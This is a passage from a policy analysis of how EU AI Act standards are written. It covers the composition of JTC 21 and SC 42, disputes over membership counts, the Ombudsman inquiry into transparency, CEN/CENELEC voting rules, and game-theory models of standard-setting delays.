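The political scientist Stephen Krasner concentrated on how the benefits are divided. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he examined broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). He argued that governments in these fields mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

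In Krasner's account, power settled these disagreements. Governments created international rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could resolve the conflict alone, and the rules changed when the balance of power did. Broadcasting and remote sensing had no international regime, because power was unequal and governments didn't agree on basic principles.

Game theorists model this kind of conflict with a game called *Battle of the Sexes*. In GameTheory.net's version, a husband and wife have arranged to go out but cannot remember whether they chose the boxing match or the opera. He prefers boxing and she prefers opera, but both would rather be together than apart. Mattli and Büthe build on the same game in their paper on international standards.

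Suppose a large economy and a small one have each drafted a safety standard, and each wants the other to adopt its draft. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each side.

| Outcome | Value to the large economy | Value to the small economy |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the large economy's draft | 4 | 3 |
| Both adopt the small economy's draft | 3 | 4 |
| Each keeps its own draft | 1 | 1 |

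If the small economy moves first and commits to its own draft, the large one does best to follow, since following gives it 3 and keeping its own draft gives it 1. The small economy gets the draft it wanted because it moved first. Now suppose the large economy's home market is so big that keeping its own draft is worth 3.5 to it, even if nobody else joins. It will no longer follow, because 3.5 is better than 3. The small economy would get 1 if it stuck to its draft, so it does better to accept the large economy's draft and get 3, even if it moved first.

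In this example, resources matter more than timing only when the rich side does better alone than by following. If going alone were worth 2.5 instead of 3.5, the large economy would still have followed. European standards make going alone less attractive because a provider that ignores them loses the legal presumption of conformity. A rich company therefore has more reason to join the committee and influence the draft than to stay away. Ignoring a benchmark carries no legal penalty, so a leading developer can more easily publish its own test and leave others to decide whether to use it.

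### What resources buy in AI safety

Committee work takes staff time and travel over several years, and companies usually pay for their own experts. The EU gives grants to organisations that represent other interests. On average, it pays €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, receives €1.65 million. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover the groups' work on all European standards, not only those for AI. According to the Commission, the grants offset most of the costs of participation, but the groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of specialised skills.

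The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a full set of evaluations takes substantial time and computing resources, and that outside testing has no settled source of funding. An evaluator without its own money has to find a sponsor, and the companies that make frontier models are among the sponsors most interested in them.

Control of access to models may be the most valuable resource, and it depends little on the order in which people joined a committee. Without a legal requirement, a company that completed its first frontier model last month has as much control over who tests it as an older rival has over its own models. The Forum recommends giving outside testers only the minimum information they need, and lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve them.

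### Evidence that money does not settle everything

Mattli and Büthe's 2003 paper, subtitled *Technological Rationality or Primacy of Power?*, gives an explanation closer to the lock-in account than to either of the two in its subtitle. Like their later book, it traces companies' early or late start to how well their country's standards system fits the international one.

They found that company size, taken alone, had a strong effect on participation, with larger companies more involved, but that it made no difference once they controlled for other factors. This surprised them because the usual view is that large companies use standardisation to turn their own specifications into the industry's.

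The result is weaker evidence against the resources account than it seems. Controlling for committee experience could hide the effect of money if larger companies are more likely to have experienced staff. Suppose there are 100 large companies and 100 small ones, and 75 of the large companies and 25 of the small ones have an employee who has served on a standards committee. If 80 percent of companies with experienced staff take part and only 20 percent of the others do, then 65 large companies and 35 small ones will take part. A study that compares only companies with the same experience will find no effect of size, although large companies take part almost twice as often. Money could still explain the difference if large companies use it to hire the experienced people. The survey question also measured how often companies tried to take part, not how often they got what they wanted.

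Voting rules are better evidence that money has limited influence. ISO and IEC have one member organisation per country, and each has one vote when a draft comes up for final confirmation. The American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS, 2011) reports that American standards organisations and companies complained that European countries voted as a block and imposed their preferences on everyone else. The complaint comes from interested parties and does not prove that the Europeans did so. But organisations from the world's largest economy would be unlikely to make it if wealth alone were enough to win.

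The Americans responded by demanding a fundamental restructuring of the voting system, as one would expect from the resources account. Mattli and Büthe note that scholars who emphasise state power could go further and expect the strongest actors to set up rival institutions when existing ones don't serve them. Büthe and Mattli concluded in their 2011 book that influence in these bodies does not depend on a state's economic power, but they were studying organisations that powerful countries had not abandoned.

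In JTC 21, too, the richest participants did not take every important post. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the AI Act standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But EU money helps pay for the organisation's work, which also suggests that resources matter and that a government can redistribute some of them.

### Resources that come from having been early

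The resources account also doesn't easily explain where resources come from, since some may be rewards for arriving first. Harvey Levin, who wrote about the economics of satellite orbits, described how countries obtained rights to build satellite systems on a first-come, first-served basis. Developing countries feared that by the time they were ready, they would have to use higher frequencies, which cost more in research and engineering. Latecomers could therefore seem to lack technology partly because earlier countries had taken the cheaper frequencies.

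Wealth had helped decide who came first, since a country needed a space industry to claim an orbit. The early start reduced later costs, and wealthy countries defended that advantage. Levin records that Brazil initiated the withdrawal of a proposal that would supposedly have left the cheaper, lower frequencies to poorer countries, after developed countries resisted it to protect their investments.

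AI evaluators could go through a similar cycle. An organisation that tests one frontier model learns how to test the next, and can use its record to attract staff and funding. Ten years later it may have the largest budget in the field, and an observer who didn't know its history would conclude that money explained its influence. But the money may also have come first, if the organisation won its first contract because a wealthy founder had paid for its laboratory. Studying poor organisations that started early and rich ones that started late would help separate the effects of wealth and an early start.

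Changes in circumstances can also help distinguish the two accounts. The table lists what one would expect in each case if one account were the whole explanation. Most real cases will involve both, so the predictions are most useful for judging which influence is stronger. "Early members" include the first drafters of a standard, the first evaluators and panel members, and the people behind the first widely used benchmarks.

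| What changes | If early choices lock in later ones | If concentration is useful coordination | If resources decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better option appears | Early members and their tools stay, even when switching would be worth the cost | Users switch once the benefit exceeds the cost, and early members stay only if they are still among the best qualified | The better option wins only if it suits the richest actors, and early members stay only if they are rich or have rich backers |
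| A rich latecomer arrives | It has to work with the existing texts and office-holders, and money brings it little influence unless it can persuade many others to switch at the same time | It gains influence to the extent that it brings useful expertise or a better tool | It soon gains influence, and poorer early members lose theirs |
| Procedure changes | Influence moves to newcomers if the new rule makes old choices easier to reopen, for example through fixed terms for chairs, and otherwise stays where it is | Much the same tools and experts remain, because the rule has not changed which tests work or who understands them | Rich actors adapt to the new rule and keep their influence, or take the work to another body |

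## Who takes part in writing the standards

The lock-in, coordination and resources accounts each imply something about who sits on JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, and how they became members. But nobody has published a full list of JTC 21's members, and the two available counts differ on whether industry has a majority.

### The rival counts of JTC 21

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published the more detailed count in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). The group's researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and counted people who mentioned the committee on their own profiles or whom other users' posts clearly described as involved. They added a few people from other sources, such as online profiles of conference speakers.

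Of the 143 people identified, 78 (55 percent) worked for companies or consultancies, with 54 at companies and 24 at consultancies. Another 23 (16 percent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 percent) from civil society organisations. The remaining 29 did not fall into any of these groups.

More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had only one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. Four people are less than 3 percent of the 143, so no company dominates by numbers alone.

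Two months later, on 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched its own questionnaire, which covered members' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered or how large each group was. The results are on an online platform that only committee members and a few officials can open.

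The European Commission itself had given a different answer on 8 January 2025, when its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants, though it had no official figures. Many new members from outside industry could have joined in the following nine weeks, but it is at least as likely that the questionnaire classified people differently or that industry experts were less inclined to answer it.

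Both counts come from parties with a stake in the result. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part, so a count that shows a diverse committee suits them.

### How both counts could be right

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete. The Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so at least 57 were missing. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the industry share would be 39 percent if none of the missing 57 came from companies or consultancies, and 68 percent if all of them did. The group saw no reason to think some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. But consultants may do so to attract clients, which would inflate their share.

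The questionnaire could have erred in the opposite direction, by understating industry's share of the committee. Suppose 110 of 200 experts come from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 40 percent of the industry experts and 60 percent of the others answer, there will be 44 replies from industry and 54 from everyone else. Industry would then account for 45 percent of the replies but 55 percent of the members. Such a gap in response rates is plausible, because the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group that sent out the questionnaire, and civil society members had an obvious interest in the subject.

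How each count classified consultants may matter even more. Corporate Europe Observatory added them to the industry total. The committee's questionnaire had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant might well choose. The group's own figures include 36 people from academia, think tanks and civil society. If the 29 unclassified people all worked for public authorities or were independent, the total would rise to 65, or 45 percent. If just 7 of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, it would reach 72, just over half of the 143, so the two counts could describe the same people.

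Nobody outside the committee can tell which label is more accurate, because consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and their clients may include technology companies and governments.

### Seats, hours and posts

Even an accurate head count would not measure influence, because it treats an expert who attends one meeting a year the same as one who drafts text every week. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that such committees may have more than a hundred members on paper, but about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If those five mostly work for large companies, it makes little difference whether industry accounts for 45 or 55 percent of the members.

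National committees decide how each country votes on a European draft. A few national standards bodies publish their members, so Corporate Europe Observatory could use official lists for its national figures. This makes them more reliable than its figure for JTC 21, which relied on online profiles. Industry made up more than half of the members in all three countries.

| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
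|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | No figure given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | No figure given | No figure given |

The British body still takes part in European standardisation despite Brexit. Its committee had just two members from civil society. Three countries are a small sample, and bodies that publish their membership lists may differ from those that do not. But if the others are similar, civil society has a smaller share of members on the national committees that decide countries' votes than it has in JTC 21 itself.

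A multinational can be represented in many national committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said a company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch if it pays the membership fees. Other sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. During JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. One experienced expert described seeing people from seven countries make similar points as if they had reached a consensus, though they all had the same manager.

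That expert spoke anonymously to a group that campaigns on this issue, so the account alone is weak evidence. Dornier, who spoke under her own name, similarly described experts from one company defending each other's comments on behalf of different countries. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, also told the group that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when non-profits mobilise everything they can. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the imbalance in his own committee.

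Company employees also hold some of the most influential posts. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee has agreed. But one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can still influence a meeting by abstaining in a way that encourages others to object, or by asking for clarification at the right moment.

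Organisations outside industry also hold some leadership posts. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union body ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness task group since JTC 21 created it in January 2023. The consumer group ANEC recently gained a co-chair there. The task group monitors who takes part, publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and proposes ways to make the process more inclusive, but it does not write standards. Companies have more people in the committees that decide on the text.

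### Why outsiders cannot check the membership

The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was keeping the membership list and minutes from the public because of personal data protection and copyright. Every committee member can see the list, but it does not show employers or clients, so even a leaked copy would not settle the dispute over consultants. CEN and CENELEC also state in their internal regulations that working documents should not leave the organisations that cooperate in their work.

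Committee members could reveal where their colleagues work, but the code of conduct restricts this. Under the full clause, which the Commission sent to the Ombudsman, members who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants without prior consent. The clause resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not say who said it. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code more broadly, as committing participants to reveal neither the identity nor the affiliation of others.

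Read literally, the clause would not stop members from saying who sits on the committee, but they seem to interpret it more strictly. A participant from a non-profit told the campaign group that the confidentiality rules were so broad that they could not even discuss who was on the committee. Many members still mention their own role on LinkedIn, which is how the group counted them.

The Commission pointed out that anyone can register with their national standards body and ask to take part. They would then see the list and the minutes, but the rules would bar them from publishing what they found. In the autumn of 2024, Hallensleben did publish an overview of several dozen standards and other documents in preparation. He called this highly unusual for a standards committee and said the intense interest in the work justified it.

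### What keeps civil society out

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, where a committee of engineers may have most of the expertise it needs. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has pointed out that many of the Act's requirements are ambiguous, such as the rule that remaining risk must be "acceptable". Deciding how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system takes knowledge of discrimination law and the people affected, as well as software.

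Experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that people with that knowledge face several obstacles. They usually have to pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that consolidating feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. The participant from the non-profit organisation waited nine months to get access to documents, while some company experts had worked on standards for twenty years and knew the rules by heart. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that companies with an internal policy on a subject can offer it as a starting point when a working group calls for contributions. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

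EU grants to Small Business Standards, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC offset some of these disadvantages, and total funding grew between 2015 and 2023. But the amounts do not match how active each organisation is on AI. ECOS, the environmental group, receives more than twice as much as ETUC. Yet the European Commission described ECOS as apparently just monitoring the AI standards, while ETUC and ANEC take part in technical discussions.

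Other funding is more flexible. The Commission also supports StandICT.eu, which pays individual experts who need help with their costs, and has offered grants to recruit experts from universities, small companies and civil society. The children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit are active in JTC 21. The Commission says that the committee has clearly more civil society experts than the committees writing standards for other safety laws.

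The four funded organisations can argue for changes in the working groups, and the civil society members whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed they were making a difference there. But funding does not give the organisations a vote, and the national bodies vote on the finished draft. Dornier said the effect of wider participation would only become clear after the voting.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

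In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. On 16 July, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied to the request in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

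The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must monitor the work of the standards bodies in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the writing process must therefore also be open. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests on the committees.

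Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21 members' names and affiliations. The Commission had said it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho thought this position was difficult to reconcile with the Court's judgments.

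In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting of a standard, but it rejected most of the demands for openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, and that the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes and agendas because they have no legal effect. It also said it had to refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

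On this reasoning, the public would have a right to read a cited standard but not to know who wrote it. The question was hypothetical in February 2026, because the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. It began to matter in practice that October, when EN 18286 on quality management took effect.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June about the legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

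European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to increase civil society participation. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

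The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the finding concerns only the Commission's conduct. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so Anjinho did not rule on whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21. But the Commission's request for the AI standards already obliges the two organisations to describe how they have facilitated participation, and a future request could also require them to publish figures on members' employers and clients. The Commission could do this without adopting the conflict-of-interest rule that it believes would drive AI providers out.

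### Membership of SC 42

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017 and gave its secretariat to the American National Standards Institute. In January 2025 its chair was a vice president of the research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. The leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, the Japanese company Fujitsu and the American chipmaker NVIDIA, and a consultant who had worked for Microsoft for 17 years. A working group's leader, called the convenor, judges when its members have reached a consensus, which can matter a great deal when they disagree.

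These posts do not show who the ordinary members are. The latest figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, more than a decade before SC 42 was created. In that study, industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3 percent. Sources who had worked in both committees said that JTC 21 was more diverse and that technology companies were almost the only participants in the international work.

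Civil society organisations with a place in JTC 21 do not automatically have one in SC 42. Dornier estimated that following both would require them to double their resources. Several experts said that JTC 21 members sometimes mentioned that they were about to discuss a document in SC 42, which left out anyone who could not attend SC 42.

China has also sought influence through international standards. 24 Chasa reported in *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for machine learning that was developed under Chinese leadership. The report was based on a press conference that China's market regulator organised on 24 November 2026, and the regulator has an interest in presenting the adoption as a success. Adoption alone does not bring the presumption of conformity.

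According to the same announcement, China has published translations of 15 of its national AI standards, into languages including English and Lao, and plans to adapt another 78 for international use. Poorer countries such as Laos may find it much cheaper to adopt a translated standard than to send experts to years of committee meetings, but their companies and regulators would then follow rules they had no part in writing.

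### Membership and the three accounts

Differences in resources best explain why some companies are present in so many places. A multinational can pay several membership fees, send staff to each national committee and follow the international work, but most civil society groups cannot. The chair of JTC 21 acknowledged the imbalance, and the EU pays for participation, which it would have little reason to do if money did not matter.

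The coordination account explains why the committee needs company experts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that Commission officials linked the long delays in JTC 21 largely to a shortage of technical expertise. But that shortage cannot explain why one company's staff lead three national delegations, since their expertise would be just as useful if other people held those posts. High costs may also contribute to the shortage by keeping out qualified people whose employers will not pay.

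The best evidence for lock-in comes from the texts of the standards, and it is mixed. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. It could identify the editors of seven of those international texts, and six of them represented companies. An expert who worked in both committees said nobody in SC 42 had challenged its definition of risk until JTC 21 considered using it for the AI Act. By then, ISO and IEC had used the definition in a series of AI standards. It would have let companies weigh risks to people's rights against "opportunity and profit".

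JTC 21 nevertheless moved away from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. The expert said the United States and large technology companies pushed hard to use it for the Act's quality management requirements. The Microsoft employee who had edited it in SC 42 also became the editor of the corresponding European text. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

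None of this evidence shows whether the influential members joined first. The Commission's description of the questionnaire does not mention a question about when experts joined, and Corporate Europe Observatory did not record joining dates. Researchers could probably reconstruct many of the dates from LinkedIn, where users often list when they held each role. They could then check whether early members hold more posts than later ones from equally large companies.

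Joining dates would also help explain why the campaign group found, besides the current employees, at least 11 people on JTC 21 who used to work for Microsoft, IBM, Google or Huawei. If they joined while working there and stayed after leaving, their places may depend on experience they gained early, as the lock-in account would predict. If they joined afterwards, their new employers or clients may have hired them for their expertise, which would fit the coordination and resources accounts better.

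## How rules of procedure decide which standard wins

Who gets their way on a committee depends on its rules of procedure as well as its membership, because the rules determine when each member can propose a text, object to it or vote on it. EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process for the AI Act, shows how the rules work in practice. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and checks a provider uses to make sure it complies with the law.

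The table follows EN 18286 through each stage. The rules for every stage except citation come from CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026).

| Stage | Who can propose or change the text | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission request, May 2023, revised in 2025 | The Commission writes the request | The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC can refuse it |
| Work item (the formal project to write the standard) | National bodies, committees, the Commission, and European and international organisations can propose one | The technical boards can reject it, and it fails unless five countries commit to take part |
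| Drafting, to 14 October 2025 | Experts appointed by national bodies | Members can delay it through sustained opposition, but a majority of national bodies can overrule them |
| Public enquiry, 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Anyone can send comments through a national body | National bodies can vote against it |
| Formal vote, closed 11 June 2026 | Nobody, except to correct errors | National bodies can vote against it |
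| Adoption, 12 July 2026 | Nobody | A member can appeal |
| Citation in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 | Nobody | The Commission can refuse to cite it |

### Starting a project and stopping rival ones

The Commission's first request to CEN and CENELEC set a deadline of April 2025. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, the Commission replaced that request with one that had a deadline of August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for EN 18286 by more than 14 months and met the second by a few weeks.

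Companies and charities cannot submit proposals directly to the technical boards. They have to persuade their national standards body or work through a European association. Once the boards adopt a work item, a standstill obligation bars national bodies from doing anything that could undermine the future European standard, such as publishing a conflicting standard. One of the few exceptions allows a country to adopt a published ISO or IEC standard unchanged if no European standard exists. An international standard is therefore the easiest alternative for a country to publish while the European one is being drafted.

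Standstill lasts as long as the European standard exists. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their members must also publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In Arthur's model, adopters choose the leading technology because it benefits them. The CEN and CENELEC rules instead remove the competing national standards, which locks in the winner more firmly than adopters' choices could.

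### Writing the draft

National bodies appoint the experts who draft a standard in a working group, but these experts serve in a personal capacity and do not vote on behalf of their countries. The consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), so the early participants were not all from industry.

The chair of JTC 21 and the leaders of its working groups can serve for six years, and their terms can then be extended by up to three years at a time, without limit. Someone appointed when the committee started in 2021 could therefore stay until 2027 without renewal, by which time the first AI Act standards should be finished. Chairs of committees that CEN and CENELEC share with ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, serve for only two years and can be reappointed once, for up to two more.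 Applying that rule to JTC 21 would give newcomers a chance at the posts much sooner.

A chair must be impartial and has no vote, but judges whether the members have reached a consensus and decides when to send a draft out for voting. If consensus proves impossible, a majority of the national bodies can decide, as long as the committee records the opposition. One company therefore cannot block a draft permanently, though it can take up a lot of the committee's time. EN 18286 didn't need a majority decision at this stage because the working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

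### The public enquiry and the vote

The public enquiry lasts twelve weeks and is the best opportunity to comment for anyone who missed the drafting. The committee has to consider every comment and decide what to do about it. National bodies also vote on the draft during the enquiry.

The formal vote comes later and lasts eight weeks. National bodies can approve the final text, reject it with reasons, or abstain, but they can't make their approval conditional on changes. The committee keeps further comments for the next review of the standard, which may be up to five years away. A company that first notices a problem during the formal vote therefore usually has to wait years for a correction, unless enough countries reject the whole text.

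EN 18286 went through CEN, whose members approve a standard if it passes two tests:

- At least 55 percent of the members that vote are in favour.
- The countries in favour have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries that vote.

Abstentions do not count. If the Commission requested the standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 members from the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway and Iceland). The double count comes from a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. If the 29 approve the text, CEN adopts it even if the full membership rejects it. If only the full membership approves it, CEN's technical board discusses it, and the 29 make the final decision if the board can't agree.

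Suppose all 34 members vote, and only Germany, France and Italy vote against. The table shows the result in CEN and in CENELEC, which use different rules. CENELEC gives each country a fixed weight between 3 and 29 and requires both a simple majority of members and 71 percent of the weighted votes.

| Count | Members in favour | Population or weighted votes in favour | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
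| CEN, all members | 31 of 34 | 66.4% | 65% | Passes |
| CEN, EEA members | 26 of 29 | 53.7% | 65% | Fails |
| CENELEC, all members | 31 of 34 | 78.9% | 71% | Passes |
| CENELEC, EEA members | 26 of 29 | 73.9% | 71% | Passes |

In CEN, the three countries could stop the standard, because the final decision would go to the group where they can block it. In CENELEC, they would lose both counts and have to adopt a standard they had opposed. So the choice between the two organisations can decide the result, and a joint committee such as JTC 21 can make that choice by simple majority. The committee is supposed to move a project only if the content suits the other organisation better. Nothing suggests that JTC 21 has moved a project to win a vote.

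Abstaining can also change the outcome. If only Germany and France oppose a text and every other EEA member supports it, the countries in favour have 66.7 percent of the population, and the text passes. If Spain abstains, their share falls to 62.7 percent and the text fails. A Spanish committee that abstained because its members could not agree would therefore help the opponents. This gives companies a reason to join the committees of several large countries, where preventing agreement may be enough to defeat a text.

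In ISO and IEC each country has one vote, so Germany's counts no more than Iceland's, although Germany has about 200 times as many people. In the example, Germany, France and Italy would have three votes against 31. A company that wants to influence an international standard can therefore gain as much from persuading a small country's committee as a large one's. Small countries have some protection in CEN too, because 14 of the 29 EEA members can defeat a text on the first test, and the 14 smallest have less than 10 percent of the EEA members' population. But three large countries can also block a text in CEN, which they cannot do in ISO or IEC.

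### Why ISO/IEC 42001 lost

Before writing a standard, CEN and CENELEC must find out whether published international work on the subject would be acceptable as a European standard. This gives SC 42, the international AI committee, a head start. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) noted that SC 42 had been developing AI standards since 2018, many of them on topics in the Commission's request. They also warned that adopting SC 42's texts could further dilute the influence of weaker European participants, because experts from all over the world write those texts.

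ISO/IEC 42001 had that head start and powerful backers, but the European Commission rejected it for Article 17, partly because of its concept of risk. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose an AI system for screening job applicants wrongly rejects some people with disabilities. Under the first definition, a company can consider the damage to its reputation alongside the money it saves by hiring faster. Under the second, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, which the savings do not make any less likely or severe.

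Although the Commission could not forbid JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, it could refuse to cite the standard for Article 17, so the committee wrote its own text. The rejection is weak evidence of how closer cases would be decided, because ISO/IEC 42001 also differed from the Act in its basic purpose.

### How much international text survives

Some international text still ended up in EN 18286. In the October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), 12 of the first 14 definitions come from ISO or IEC documents, several with changes. They cover terms such as "audit", "competence" and "corrective action", which ISO uses in its management standards in many industries. Keeping these terms is closer to the useful coordination described in the previous sections than to lock-in, since a company can use one vocabulary for several systems. An annex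 also matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies that already follow it can reuse some of their work.

The other drafts vary. In November 2025 ETUC listed seven projects in the JTC 21 working group on engineering. ISO and IEC were leading four of them:

- an overview of language-processing tasks
- methods for evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems
- a standard on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its operation
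- statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks

JTC 21 was writing its own standards on datasets, bias, computer vision, risk management, trustworthiness and cybersecurity. Nobody has published a comparison of the wording, so the share of international text in the final standards is unknown. In January 2025, before most of the drafts were complete, Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that more than a third of the projects were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. The list suggests that JTC 21 has kept international work most in technical test methods. It has been more likely to write its own text on subjects where the Act protects people's rights, such as risk and bias.

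Logging is a partial exception, because the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. ISO registered its draft in September 2025 and planned a three-month ballot from 18 November. ETUC's newsletter invited the European experts to work on the draft with their national bodies. The experts could still influence the text, but through a ballot that included countries outside Europe and gave each national body one vote.

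Adopting an international text also affects who can revise it. CEN and CENELEC normally review a European standard at least every five years, but for standards that adopt ISO or IEC documents they rely on the international organisations' reviews instead of starting their own. A European consumer group that wanted to change such a standard would therefore need to take part in international work, which many such groups cannot afford.

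### Consensus as a war of attrition

JTC 21 lost more than a year to the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. In 2012, the economists Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe modeled how such disputes cause delay. They described consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side tries to win by waiting for the other to give up.

In the model, two sponsors each have a proposal for a standard. Both would rather accept the other's proposal than have no standard, but each prefers its own. They cannot merge the proposals or pay each other to give in. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. Waiting therefore tends to select the better proposal, but everyone loses from the delay.

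How long the delay lasts depends on vested interest, which is how much more a sponsor gains if its own proposal wins than if the other one does. Suppose, in a simplified version where both sides know all the values, that each side gets 10 points if its own text wins and 6 if the other text wins, and loses 0.25 points for each month of waiting. Waiting another month is only worthwhile if the chance that the other side gives in that month, multiplied by the 4 points at stake, makes up for the 0.25 points lost, so the chance must be 1 in 16. With both sides equally likely to give in, the dispute lasts 8 months on average.

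Each side can expect to end up with 6 points, the same as if it had given in on the first day. Tossing a coin at the start would have given them 8 each on average. If the losing side got only 2 points instead of 6, the vested interest would double to 8 points and the average delay would double to 16 months.

A coin toss ignores quality, so it is less attractive when one proposal is much better than the other. Farrell and Simcoe found that either method can outperform the other. A neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better, because sponsors have some time to show how strongly they believe in their proposals but can't prolong the dispute indefinitely. Farrell and Simcoe also found that reducing vested interest shortens the delay and can give sponsors more reason to improve their proposals beforehand.

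For AI standards, the model suggests that early choices may delay a decision even when they don't determine it. A company that has organised its compliance work around ISO/IEC 42001 would face extra costs if Europe chose a different text, so it has more reason to hold out.

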